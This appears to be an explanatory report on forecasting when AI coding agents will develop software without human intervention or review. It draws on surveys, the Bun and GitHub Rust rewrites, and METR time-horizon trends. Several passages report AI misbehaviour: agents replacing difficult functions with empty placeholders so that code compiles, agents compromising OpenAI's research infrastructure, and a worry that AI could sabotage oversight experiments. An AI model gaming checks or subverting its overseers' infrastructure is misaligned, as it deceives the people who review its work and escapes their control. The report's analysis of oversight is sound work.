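# Forecasting How Quickly AI Will Move from Supervised to Unsupervised Software Development

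## What human supervision of AI coding consists of

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task over many steps. A programmer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the existing code, edits files, runs commands and tests whether the result works. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are among the most widely used coding agents. Earlier tools mostly completed the line or function the programmer was already typing.

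Agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people there still direct the work, correct it and review it before release. A forecast of unsupervised software development predicts when they will stop. Development is unsupervised only when changes to the code reach users with no intervention and no human review, though someone may still set the goal. An intervention is a correction, redirection or contribution that a person makes while the agent is working. In human review, a person reads the finished change and decides whether to accept it. A team can give up one of these activities long before another.

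### One change from request to release

Suppose an online shop's confirmation emails show customers abroad the wrong delivery time, and a developer gives the fault to an agent.

The developer starts by setting the goal. "Fix the time bug" would leave the agent to guess how much of the shop's code it may change, so practised users also write down what must work at the end and which files are off limits. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with their usual agents, then studied 102 Reddit threads on the subject. One developer in those threads advised stating the end condition in a single line: "done = this test passes and nothing outside file X changes". This kind of automated test is a short program that runs the software and reports whether it behaved as expected. For the shop, it might place an order from Tokyo and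 compare the time in the email with the correct time.

An agent may stop and ask for permission before it does more than edit code, such as installing a library or reading a file that holds the database password. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) distinguishes pauses that the surrounding program enforces, for instance before every terminal command, from questions that the AI model raises when something is unclear. Developers can also approve some actions in advance. Reading the code afterwards can't replace this check, because a command can delete customer records and leave no trace in the finished change.

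A developer who is watching may also intervene. If the agent begins to rewrite how the whole shop handles dates, the developer can stop it and restate the task, or make the small fix by hand. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026, and 57% said they watch the output and step in when needed. Asked why they intervene, 65% said the agent misunderstands the task or heads in the wrong direction, 54% that it picks a wrong or overcomplicated approach, and 51% that it changes more than they requested. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. Most corrections therefore bring what the agent is building back to what the person meant, and better coding skill alone may not remove the need for them.

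When the agent finishes, it submits a pull request, a proposed set of code changes. Automated tests run, and another AI system may add comments. A colleague reads the diff, which shows every line added or removed, and either sends the change back or merges it into the shared code.

A merged change still has to be released. WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Says Claude Now Writes 80% of Its Production Code* (2026) lists steps before deployment that include a scan for security flaws, control of permissions and a rollback path, meaning a way to restore the previous version. Once the new emails are going out, someone has to watch error counts and complaints, and roll the change back if orders start failing.

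Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which researchers score AI systems, cover only part of this route. The well-known benchmark SWE-bench contains 2,294 real problem reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. Alenezi (2026) explains in *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* that such problems span several files and that a solution has to pass the project's existing tests. Passing those tests doesn't mean that the people responsible for the code would have merged the solution.

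### Practice in late 2026

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the website The State of AI. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The share is probably lower across the wider industry. In a survey by the software company Sonar, also covered by EconoTimes, respondents estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025.

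All of these figures measure who wrote the code, which is a poor guide to how closely it was supervised. A line that Claude wrote after four corrections, and that an engineer then read and approved, counts the same as a line nobody looked at. Google's engineers approve the code in its 75% figure. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude reviews the code at Anthropic but a human still approves it. It is hard to tell from outside how much that approval adds. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic looked back at past failures of its claude.ai service and found that its automated reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. The reviewer would have missed the rest, but all of the bugs had also got past the checks Anthropic was using at the time.

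One person now often oversees several agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, and that a growing number of its researchers ran four or more agents at once. It also reports that people still stepped in during over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 69% agreed that line-by-line review cannot keep up with agent-generated code, and Hale's *AI agents are great at writing new code* (2026) calls reviewing the next bottleneck.

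### Activities that shrink at different speeds

In little more than a year, people at Anthropic handed nearly all code writing over to AI but kept final approval. The activities between writing and approval have also changed in different ways.

Watching an agent as it works may have become more common. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found four forms of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. The interviewees rarely monitored agents in real time, and the researchers suspect this was because they were handing over small tasks that agents finished quickly. A year later, 57% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said that they watch and step in. The two samples are too different to establish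 a rise (12 of the 17 interviewees worked at one large technology company), but longer tasks give an agent more room to go wrong, so some kinds of supervision may not decline steadily. There is also evidence that some developers leave agents unattended. Park and colleagues had to add a stage called "wait", in which the developer leaves the agent alone and does something else, to a classic account of how people supervise autopilots and industrial robots. Some Reddit users described runs that lasted for days.

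The developers said that heavier planning made the long runs possible. They stated non-goals, had a second AI system look for flaws in the plan, and broke features into smaller pieces than they would have when coding by hand. But they delegated review to other agents more than any other stage. Some had models from different companies audit each other's work. Others ran separate passes for security, missing tests and needless complexity.

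The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed also read less code by treating passing tests as proof that the code was right. One argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the code as a black box and never read it. A change released this way would count as unsupervised under the strict definition, even though a person had worked hard to specify what it must do.

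People often approve an AI agent's actions without paying close attention to them. Wu and colleagues asked about seven kinds of action, from reading sensitive files to using the internet, and 64% of respondents often approved at least one kind without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. It was 70% among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who did not. Some of this is sensible, since a familiar, harmless command needs little thought, but a company that measures supervision by counting approvals will overestimate how much supervision it has.

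Developers' wishes are more conservative than some of these habits. Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *You Shall Not Pass!*, asked 448 developers at Microsoft where they wanted AI to play the biggest role over the next one to three years, and what they did not want it to handle. They sorted the 1,535 answers onto a five-level scale:

| Level | Who decides and who acts |
|---|---|
| 1 | The developer does both; AI has no role |
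| 2 | AI suggests; the developer decides and does the work |
| 3 | AI may do the work, but it takes effect only after the developer signs off |
| 4 | AI decides and acts; the developer may veto |
| 5 | AI decides and acts with minimal human involvement |

In 74% of the answers the developer stopped at level 3 or below, while 10% reached level 4 (an optional veto) and 16% reached level 5 (full automation). Oddly, more people accepted full automation than an optional veto, perhaps because developers who are ready to give up sign-off see little use in a veto. Compared with ordinary development, the odds of accepting a higher level were 1.67 times as high for testing and other quality work, and 0.42 times as high for design and planning. These are stated preferences from a single company, and employers may overrule them.

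Differences between people seem to matter more than differences between tasks. In Wu and colleagues' data on how much autonomy developers actually grant, the developer's identity accounted for 27.6% of the variation and the type of activity for 2.1%, with the rest unexplained. The pattern is similar in the Microsoft data, although task type did have an effect there. The factors Choudhuri and colleagues measured together explained 7% of the variation, and allowing each developer a personal baseline raised that to 49%. So supervision may decline developer by developer, with cautious and permissive colleagues on the same team, before it declines for any type of work as a whole.

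These studies provide the least information about watching the software after release. This activity is missing from both the seven stages that Park and colleagues describe and the four forms in the earlier interviews.

People give up different kinds of supervision at different rates, and the share of changes made without any supervision cannot exceed the share made without the kind they give up most slowly. Suppose that 70% of a firm's changes go through without an intervention and 40% go through without human review. The share that goes through with neither could be anywhere from 10% (70 + 40 − 100), if the two groups overlap as little as possible, to 40%, if no unreviewed change involves an intervention. If only 5% of changes went through without review, the unsupervised share could not exceed 5%, however rarely people intervened.

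### Why the timing matters

Employers have to decide now how many agents to pay for and how many reviewers to keep. A study of more than 700 software firms found that agents greatly increased the code developers produced but not the software the firms shipped, according to Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026). If human review lasts another five years, buying more agents may mostly lengthen the queue of code waiting for review. If human review ends in a year, firms that have just reorganised around it will have to reorganise again. Universities face the same uncertainty over a longer period. Alenezi, after reviewing 48 studies, argues that they should train engineers more for judgment, verification and directing agents than for producing code, but students who start such a course today will graduate years from now.

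Supervision is a growing part of a developer's job. Anthropic described the primary human role in building software in 2026 as orchestrating agents and evaluating their output. Engineers who have moved from writing code to checking it therefore have a direct stake in how long the checking lasts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 83% of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, but 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half admitted that they sometimes accepted code they only partly understood because redoing it would take too long, and 46% feared being held accountable for work that they could not fully understand or that no longer felt like their own. In the smaller survey by Shukla and colleagues, 12 of 21 engineers feared losing their own understanding of the codebase.

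The people most worried about when AI will develop software unsupervised are those who study the risks of advanced AI, because the companies whose agents write the most code are also building the next generation of AI. According to *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, some observers see the early stages of a loop in which AI improves itself, while others see tools inside human-driven work, no more dramatic than the arrival of modern programming languages. In the first view, human review is one of the few points at which a person could notice something wrong. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, companies that automate their research might lose important oversight of it, and AI systems could then sabotage experiments meant to test whether AI behaves as intended.

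The concern has some basis. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training, later restoring it under tighter restrictions. The company also concedes that more capable systems can become harder to monitor. People who share the concern can use a forecast of when people will stop reading the code to estimate how much time remains to build other checks.

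## Turning the question into one that can be answered

The question "When will coding be unsupervised?" has no single answer, because people can agree on every fact about a project and still disagree about whether anyone supervised it. Two rewrites from 2026 are good test cases. In each, agents translated a large program from one programming language into another while one engineer directed most of the work.

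### The Bun and GitHub rewrites

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Anthropic bought it in December 2025, and Claude Code runs on it. Its creator wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines in 11 days, with up to 64 copies working at once.

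Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should map onto the other, then tried the rules on three of the 1,448 files. In the main run, one copy of Claude wrote each piece of code, two more looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. Sumner watched the output for most of the 11 days. He changed the agents' instructions when they began overwriting one another's work. When they got code to compile by swapping difficult functions for empty placeholders, he told the reviewing agents to reject workarounds.

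The finished change added just over a million lines. Before merging it, Sumner confirmed that Bun's whole test suite passed and that the tests were really running. He also checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies, and he read much of the code himself. He can't have read all of it, because that would have meant reading about 3,800 lines an hour, day and night, for 11 days.

GitHub's project took longer and involved more people. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes moving the program that runs GitHub's Copilot agent to 800,000 lines of Rust. The migration took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, according to InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026). *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases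 during the migration.

GitHub promoted this migration as the work of "just one engineer and a team of agents". Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, calls that true only in a narrow sense, because Toub's teammates reviewed the work and built the code that lets other programs use the runtime. But Jovanović adds that no human read all 800,000 lines.

### The choices that fix the question

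A forecaster has to say which kind of supervision must end. Sumner intervened repeatedly but read only part of the result, while another developer might leave an agent alone all day and then read every line. Both rewrites were supervised if "unsupervised" means that nobody intervened and nobody reviewed the code, but neither was fully supervised if it means that some of the code reached users unread. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who steered more closely, using hundreds of small prompts to move part of the Ladybird web browser to Rust, about 25,000 lines in two weeks, and who called the work "human-directed, not autonomous code generation".

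The question also has to name the software and the firms. Agents are unusually well suited to rewrites because the old program serves as a specification, as Engineer's Codex observes, while a new product has no equivalent to check against. Firms also treat some of their own code differently from the rest. In *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, Kang (2026) proposes three levels of oversight for regulated industries and applies them to an imaginary bank. A new field in an internal log could go live automatically. A change to the transfer screen in the bank's app would need a person's approval before release. A change to the threshold for approving credit would need a person's approval both before the agent wrote any code and before release. One forecast date can't cover all three, yet the well-known 2025 prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code didn't specify whose code.

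The date when "most" software changes go unsupervised can be years before the date when "nearly all" do. Suppose people supervise half of a firm's changes today and that share halves every year. It would fall to 10% after 2.3 years and to 1% after 5.6 years.

The unit of counting can matter even more. If a firm merges one unreviewed rewrite of a million lines and 999 reviewed changes of 100 lines each, 91% of its new lines but only 0.1% of its changes are unreviewed. Teams differ widely in how they divide their work. Bun's million lines went in as one pull request and GitHub's 800,000 as 128. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) reports that nine Microsoft engineers merged 1,211 pull requests on a single day in October 2026. Counting by task avoids some of this problem, but then somebody has to decide whether the Bun port was one task or 1,448.

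A forecasting question with a deadline needs to specify which event must happen by then. Sumner merged the port on 14 May 2026. Claude Code first shipped with it on 17 June, and Willison later found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. Bun had not yet released the port in a numbered version when Sumner published his account on 8 July. If the deadline had been 1 June, the port would have counted if the question required only a merge, but not if it required the port to reach users.

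Finally, the result often comes from a company with a stake in it. Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that rewrote it, and GitHub sells Copilot. Outside trackers have gaps too. Amplifying's *Rust Coding Agents* reports an agent's mark on 22.2% of pull requests to public Rust projects in May 2026, but some agents work under the developer's own account and leave no mark, so the true share is probably higher.

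Other figures are based on estimates. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual Codex users had delegated work that would take a person more than eight hours. A model estimated those hours, and the sample was 0.1% of the individual users who had agreed to let OpenAI train on their requests. Delegating a task also doesn't mean the agent finished it.

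### Four measures compared

The share of code written by AI is the easiest figure to find but the least useful here, because it doesn't measure supervision. The Ladybird and Bun ports would score about the same. The share is also easy to inflate. Microsoft began testing Copilot's coding agent on the code of .NET, its software platform, in May 2025. According to daily.dev, 65.7% of the lines the agent added over ten months were tests. Tests are useful, but a firm could raise its AI share by asking for more of them. One big rewrite would also raise the share without changing anyone's daily work.

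The share of tasks finished without intervention is closer to a measure of ability, but a task can count as finished even if a reviewer later discards the result. The measure also depends on someone being available to intervene. OpenAI says that single Codex runs regularly last more than six hours, often while its staff are asleep.

A firm can raise this score by choosing easier tasks. In the .NET trial, the agent's success rate was 84.7% on cleanup and 54.5% on making code faster. A team that moved from an even mix of the two to nine cleanup tasks in ten would raise its overall rate from 70% to 82% with the same agent. Leaving out unfinished work also raises the score. The .NET team merged 535 of the agent's 878 pull requests, or 61%, but the published success rate is 67.9%. That fits a total of about 788, presumably because it excludes requests that were still open.

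The most direct measure of permission is the share of changes merged without human review. Amplifying puts it at 54.5% for agents' pull requests in the more significant public projects on GitHub in the summer of 2026. The sample was only 268 pull requests, so chance could move the figure by about six percentage points either way. Some of the changes counted as unreviewed may still have been read, since the owner of a small project may read a change carefully and merge it without filing a review.

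The opposite error is easier to exploit, because a firm can require a person to click "approve" and count the click as review. If Microsoft's nine engineers had split all 1,211 changes between them and tried to read them in an eight-hour day, they would have had about three and a half minutes for each. They concentrated on the riskier changes and on disagreements between reviewers, and left the rest to automated checks and reviewing agents. A question also has to specify that only a person's review counts. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* gives an idea of how many reviews would otherwise qualify.

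The share of incidents traced to unreviewed code is the closest measure of the harm people worry about, but it is hard to interpret without the share of changes that went unreviewed. If unreviewed changes are 10% of the total and cause 20% of incidents, each is 2.25 times as likely to cause one as a reviewed change (0.20/0.10 divided by 0.80/0.90). If they are 40% of the total and cause the same 20%, each is 0.375 times as likely, perhaps because people chose the safest changes to leave unread. A firm can lower the figure by investigating fewer causes or by classifying fewer faults as incidents. Sumner lists 19 known regressions from the Bun port, which are things that worked before it and then stopped working. One printed a stray "r" after a package name and another could crash the program, so the count depends heavily on how serious a fault must be to be included.

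The two rewrites fare differently on each measure:

| Measure | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by AI | Nearly all | Most |
| Task finished without intervention | No; Sumner corrected the agents' instructions | No; engineers contributed to the work |
| Merged without human review | By change, no; by line, partly | By change, no; by line, partly |
| Incidents traced to unreviewed code | 19 known regressions, but unclear whether anyone had read the faulty lines | Depends on whether anyone had read the faulty lines |

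The second row for GitHub relies on *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026), which notes that engineers helped build the new code and connect it to the old code. Someone who looked only at the first row could call both projects almost fully automated.

### What agents could do and what firms allow

A capability forecast predicts what agents could deliver if nobody stepped in, while a permission forecast predicts what firms will let them release. At Bun, permission came soon after capability because one person, Sumner, could both judge the agents' work and merge it. He didn't expect the port to succeed, but decided to merge it within days of seeing the tests pass.

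At a bank, the gap could last for years. Under Kang's proposal, a type of change moves to lighter oversight only after at least 20 clean deployments in a row, with a rejection rate below 5% and approval from the compliance department. That takes at least 20 weeks at one deployment a week, or five years at one a quarter. A better agent would be less likely to break the run but couldn't shorten it. If each deployment had a 5% chance of a problem, the chance that the first 20 would all be clean is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Code for functions such as credit approval, where a regulator requires human oversight, starts at the strictest level however good the agent is. Banks could choose different numbers, but any rule that requires a track record will delay permission in the same way.

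Permission can also come before capability. The owner of a public project can merge bad code without reading it, so Amplifying's 54.5% is weak evidence that agents are reliable. And a government can withdraw permission from everyone at once. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that Fable, the model Sumner had used, was unavailable for a time because of US export controls.

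Forecasting capability and permission separately makes disagreements easier to locate. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that agents will be able to handle a firm's routine changes alone by the end of 2027, and a 40% chance that the firm will let them if they can, but only 5% if they can't. The overall chance that the firm lets them is then 0.70 × 0.40 + 0.30 × 0.05, or 29.5%. Someone who agrees about the firm but is certain that agents will be capable would say 40%. Most of the remaining doubt is about what the firm will do, and another benchmark result would do little to settle it.

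### Three well-formed questions and a bad one

The question "Will AI develop most software without human supervision by 2028?" is badly formed. It doesn't specify what "most" measures, whose software it covers, whether "by 2028" means the start or the end of that year, or who decides the answer. Two forecasters could both say 60% and be predicting different things, and in 2028 each could claim to have been right by citing a project like Bun or a bank.

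These three are narrower, and a stranger could settle them:

1. **Permission in public projects.** Will Amplifying report that at least 75% of merged agent pull requests in significant public GitHub projects had no human reviewer, for a period ending in August 2027? "Significant" means that an organisation owns the project or that it has at least 10 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark. The question is void if Amplifying changes its definitions or publishes no figure by 31 October 2027.
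2. **Permission at the leading companies.** Will Anthropic, Google or OpenAI state in an official publication, before 1 January 2028, that it merged more than half of one month's production pull requests without a person reading the changes? Review by an AI system doesn't count as reading. If none of them publishes such a statement, the answer is no.
3. **Capability.** Before 1 January 2028, will a research group that doesn't sell coding agents publish a test in which one agent attempts at least 100 programming tasks, each of which takes an expert more than eight hours, and the people responsible for the code accept at least 80% of the results unedited? Nobody may intervene once a task has started, and every task started counts, including those the agent abandons.

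One way to check such a question is to answer it with existing figures. The figure for the summer of 2026 is 54.5%, so the answer to the first question would be no. The 75% threshold is also far enough above that figure that sampling error alone would be unlikely to produce a yes, which would not be true of a 58% threshold.

Precise wording has drawbacks. Data from public projects may be of little use in forecasting what banks will do, and the answer to the second question depends on what companies disclose as well as what they do. If there is a 40% chance that one of the three companies meets the threshold in time, and a 50% chance that it then says so, the right forecast is 20%.

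## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can complete

Forecasting AI capability requires a measure that has grown steadily enough to extrapolate. A widely used one is the time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, first published time horizons in March 2025 and has changed its set of tasks twice since.

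### From human timings to a trend

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports the original measurement, which used 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 while keeping all its functions.

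The researchers timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempting the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finished in one hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long (the square root of 1 × 4). The researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks instead. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and converted every result to a success or a failure.

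Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. To describe how quickly success falls, METR uses log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), so a 50% chance has log-odds of 0, an 80% chance 1.39 (the logarithm of 0.8/0.2, or 4) and a 20% chance −1.39. Log-odds can rise or fall without limit while the probability stays between 0 and 1, which makes it safe to fit a straight line to them. METR's line is

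log-odds of success = β × log₂(h/t)

where t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Converted back to probabilities, the line becomes an S-shaped logistic curve.

If an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.6, its log-odds of success are 0 on a two-hour task, a 50% chance. They are −0.6 on a four-hour task, a 35% chance, and 0.6 on a one-hour task, a 65% chance. An 80% chance requires log-odds of 1.39. Dividing 1.39 by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the 80% horizon is 2.3 doublings shorter than two hours, or about 24 minutes.

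The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's 50% horizon against its release date and fit another straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025, nearly 12 doublings in just over six years. The horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the steady growth comes from the models' results rather than the method.

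METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. OpenAI's six-hour Codex runs are therefore not evidence of a six-hour horizon, and agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. The Bun port, which up to 64 copies of Claude worked on at once, was arguably closer to many separate tasks than to a single task of several months.

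A model's success rate can also vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could tell in advance which tasks belonged to the reliable third could stop reviewing those long before the average success rate looked acceptable. Otherwise, it would have to keep checking all of them.

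### The doubling time since March 2025

METR's estimates of the doubling time have fallen by almost half, although the tasks and the choice of models changed along with them.

| Published | Tasks | Models included | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 170 | Since 2019 | 207 days (6.8 months) |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2019 | 196.5 days (6.5 months) |
| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2023 | 130.8 days (4.3 months) |
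| January 2026 | 228 | Since 2024 | 88.6 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 | New suite with much longer tasks | Recent frontier models | About 3.6 months |

For the January version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. This more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and some changed substantially. GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a GPT-4 version from late 2023 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Because the estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, the trend line became steeper. The doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days on the old task set to 131 on the new one.

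Part of the apparent acceleration came from changing the test tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. But recent growth was also faster on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 196 days for all models and 109 days for those released since 2024. Growth probably did speed up around 2024, but it is harder to say by how much because the figures for that period are based on few models.

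*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives another reason for caution about the steeper line. METR assumes that each doubling in length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, both statisticians, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks, allowing that amount to vary. They found that difficulty hardly changes between two and 30 minutes, then rises steadily. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The trend for models since 2023 starts at about 3.5 minutes, within the range where difficulty hardly changes, so some of its speed may come from these easier gains. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential.

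METR published its latest task suite on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than any in the old one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time lies between January's figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024. This is good evidence that fast growth continued through 2026, but not that it sped up.

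Models did worse on tasks that needed judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff scored new AI evaluations designed by models and considered none of them useful. Models also fell short of human performance at rating philosophical arguments. Faisal notes some progress on the design task, with Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar," up from a year earlier, when every model was "clearly below the bar."

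A likely cause is reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts. It works best when a program can check the answer at once, as in much of coding and mathematics. A program can't easily check whether a research direction was a good choice, and a person may not know for months. Software design and planning present some of the same difficulty, and Microsoft's developers were also less willing to hand them over. The new suite contains too few judgment tasks to show how fast models are improving at them. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, called such tasks "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

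### Turning a doubling time into a date

If a horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait until it reaches a target is

months = doubling time × log₂(target/current)

Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 16 hours and the question is when some agent will reach 160 hours, about a working month. That tenfold increase requires 3.32 doublings. It would take about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, about 14 months if it doubles every 4.3 months, and about 21 months at January's long-run figure of just under 6.5 months per doubling. The choice of doubling time alone changes the forecast by up to nine months.

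The starting value matters as much as the growth rate. If GPT-6 Astra's working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, 160 hours is two doublings away, which would take seven months at the fastest of these rates and 13 at the slowest. Those months count from the model's release rather than from the later date when METR publishes its measurement, because METR fits its trend to release dates.

Measured time horizons are very uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. That estimate already made Cotra's own end-of-year forecast look too low, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the model's true horizon was 66 hours, doubling every 4.3 months would bring horizons to 160 hours in July 2026, 5.5 months after its release. If it was 5.3 hours, they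 would reach 160 hours in November 2027, 21 months after release. The uncertainty in this one measurement moves the forecast by about 16 months, more than the whole range of doubling times did.

Fitting the line to many models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, the models share the same errors. If METR chose tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon would be too long, but the slope would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the doubling time than in any model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by allowing for errors in the human timings. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which would change a 14-month wait by less than a month and a half. But if METR's timings were all off by as much as individual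 people differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would lengthen or shorten the wait by about five months.

The formula also depends on growth staying exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. It rejects an S-shaped trend for now because it has seen no slowdown. That is a fair reason to leave a slowdown out of the forecast, but it is weak evidence that none is coming, since the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential. METR concedes that small differences in early data could put the estimate of the eventual ceiling almost anywhere.

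Extrapolated dates have already moved much earlier. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues calculated that the 50% horizon would reach a working month of 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031 if the trend continued. Starting from 40 hours in November 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours around mid-2027.

### From 50% reliability to 99%

No firm would stop reviewing code that fails half the time, so a forecast about supervision needs a horizon at a much higher success rate. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were between a quarter and a sixth as long as 50% horizons. If horizons double every 4.3 months, AI will reach a given horizon nine to 11 months later at 80% success than at 50%.

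GPT-5 makes a convenient example of how much further the horizon falls. METR's original figures, which tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, passed on when the model came out, were 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The calculation has three steps:

1. The gap between the two horizons is log₂(137/25), or 2.45 doublings. Over that gap the log-odds rise from 0 to 1.39, so β is 1.39/2.45, or about 0.565 per doubling.
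2. A 99% chance has log-odds of ln(0.99/0.01), or 4.60. To reach it, the task has to be 4.60/0.565, or 8.1, doublings shorter than 137 minutes.
3. Dividing 137 minutes by 2 to the power of 8.1 leaves about half a minute.

The same steps give the horizons in between:

| Success rate | Log-odds | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 137 minutes (measured) |
| 80% | 1.39 | 25 minutes (measured) |
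| 90% | 2.20 | 9 minutes |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.7 minutes |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.5 minutes |

Kang's proposed rule for banks would limit rejections to 5%. If every failure led to a rejection and every success to an acceptance, GPT-5 would have met that limit only on tasks that take an expert less than four minutes.

The half-minute figure shouldn't be taken literally. In METR's original suite, tasks that short were single steps, such as the multiple-choice question about file names, and bore little resemblance to even a small change in a real codebase. Kwa and colleagues also saw success rates jump between these tasks and those longer than a minute, so one smooth curve doesn't fit both well. The line from 25 minutes down to half a minute also includes a range where Nguyen and Fithian found that shorter tasks are hardly any easier. If they are right, cutting a task from 25 minutes to five would improve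 reliability less than the table implies.

Toby Ord proposes an alternative to the logistic curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). If an agent has the same chance of going wrong in every minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task lengthens by a fixed amount. With a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 would have a 99% horizon of about two minutes, four times as long as the logistic curve gives. But its 80% horizon would be 44 minutes, longer than the 25 minutes METR measured.

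More testing could in principle settle which curve is right, but measuring 99% reliability takes many tasks. An agent with a true success rate of 97% would still pass all 50 tasks in a varied set about 22% of the time, so a perfect score on 50 tasks couldn't establish 99% reliability. The tasks would also have to be nearly free of faults. If 2% were impossible because of mistakes in the instructions or scoring, no agent could score above 98%, and every agent's 99% horizon would appear to be zero. METR gives these difficulties as its reason for not publishing 99% horizons.

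METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow at about the same pace, because the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days up to 2025 and the 50% horizon every 207. The argument is reasonable, but it extrapolates far beyond the evidence, since in log-odds 99% is more than three times as far from 50% as 80% is. The remaining failures may also have causes, such as ambiguous instructions, that differ from those training has removed so far.

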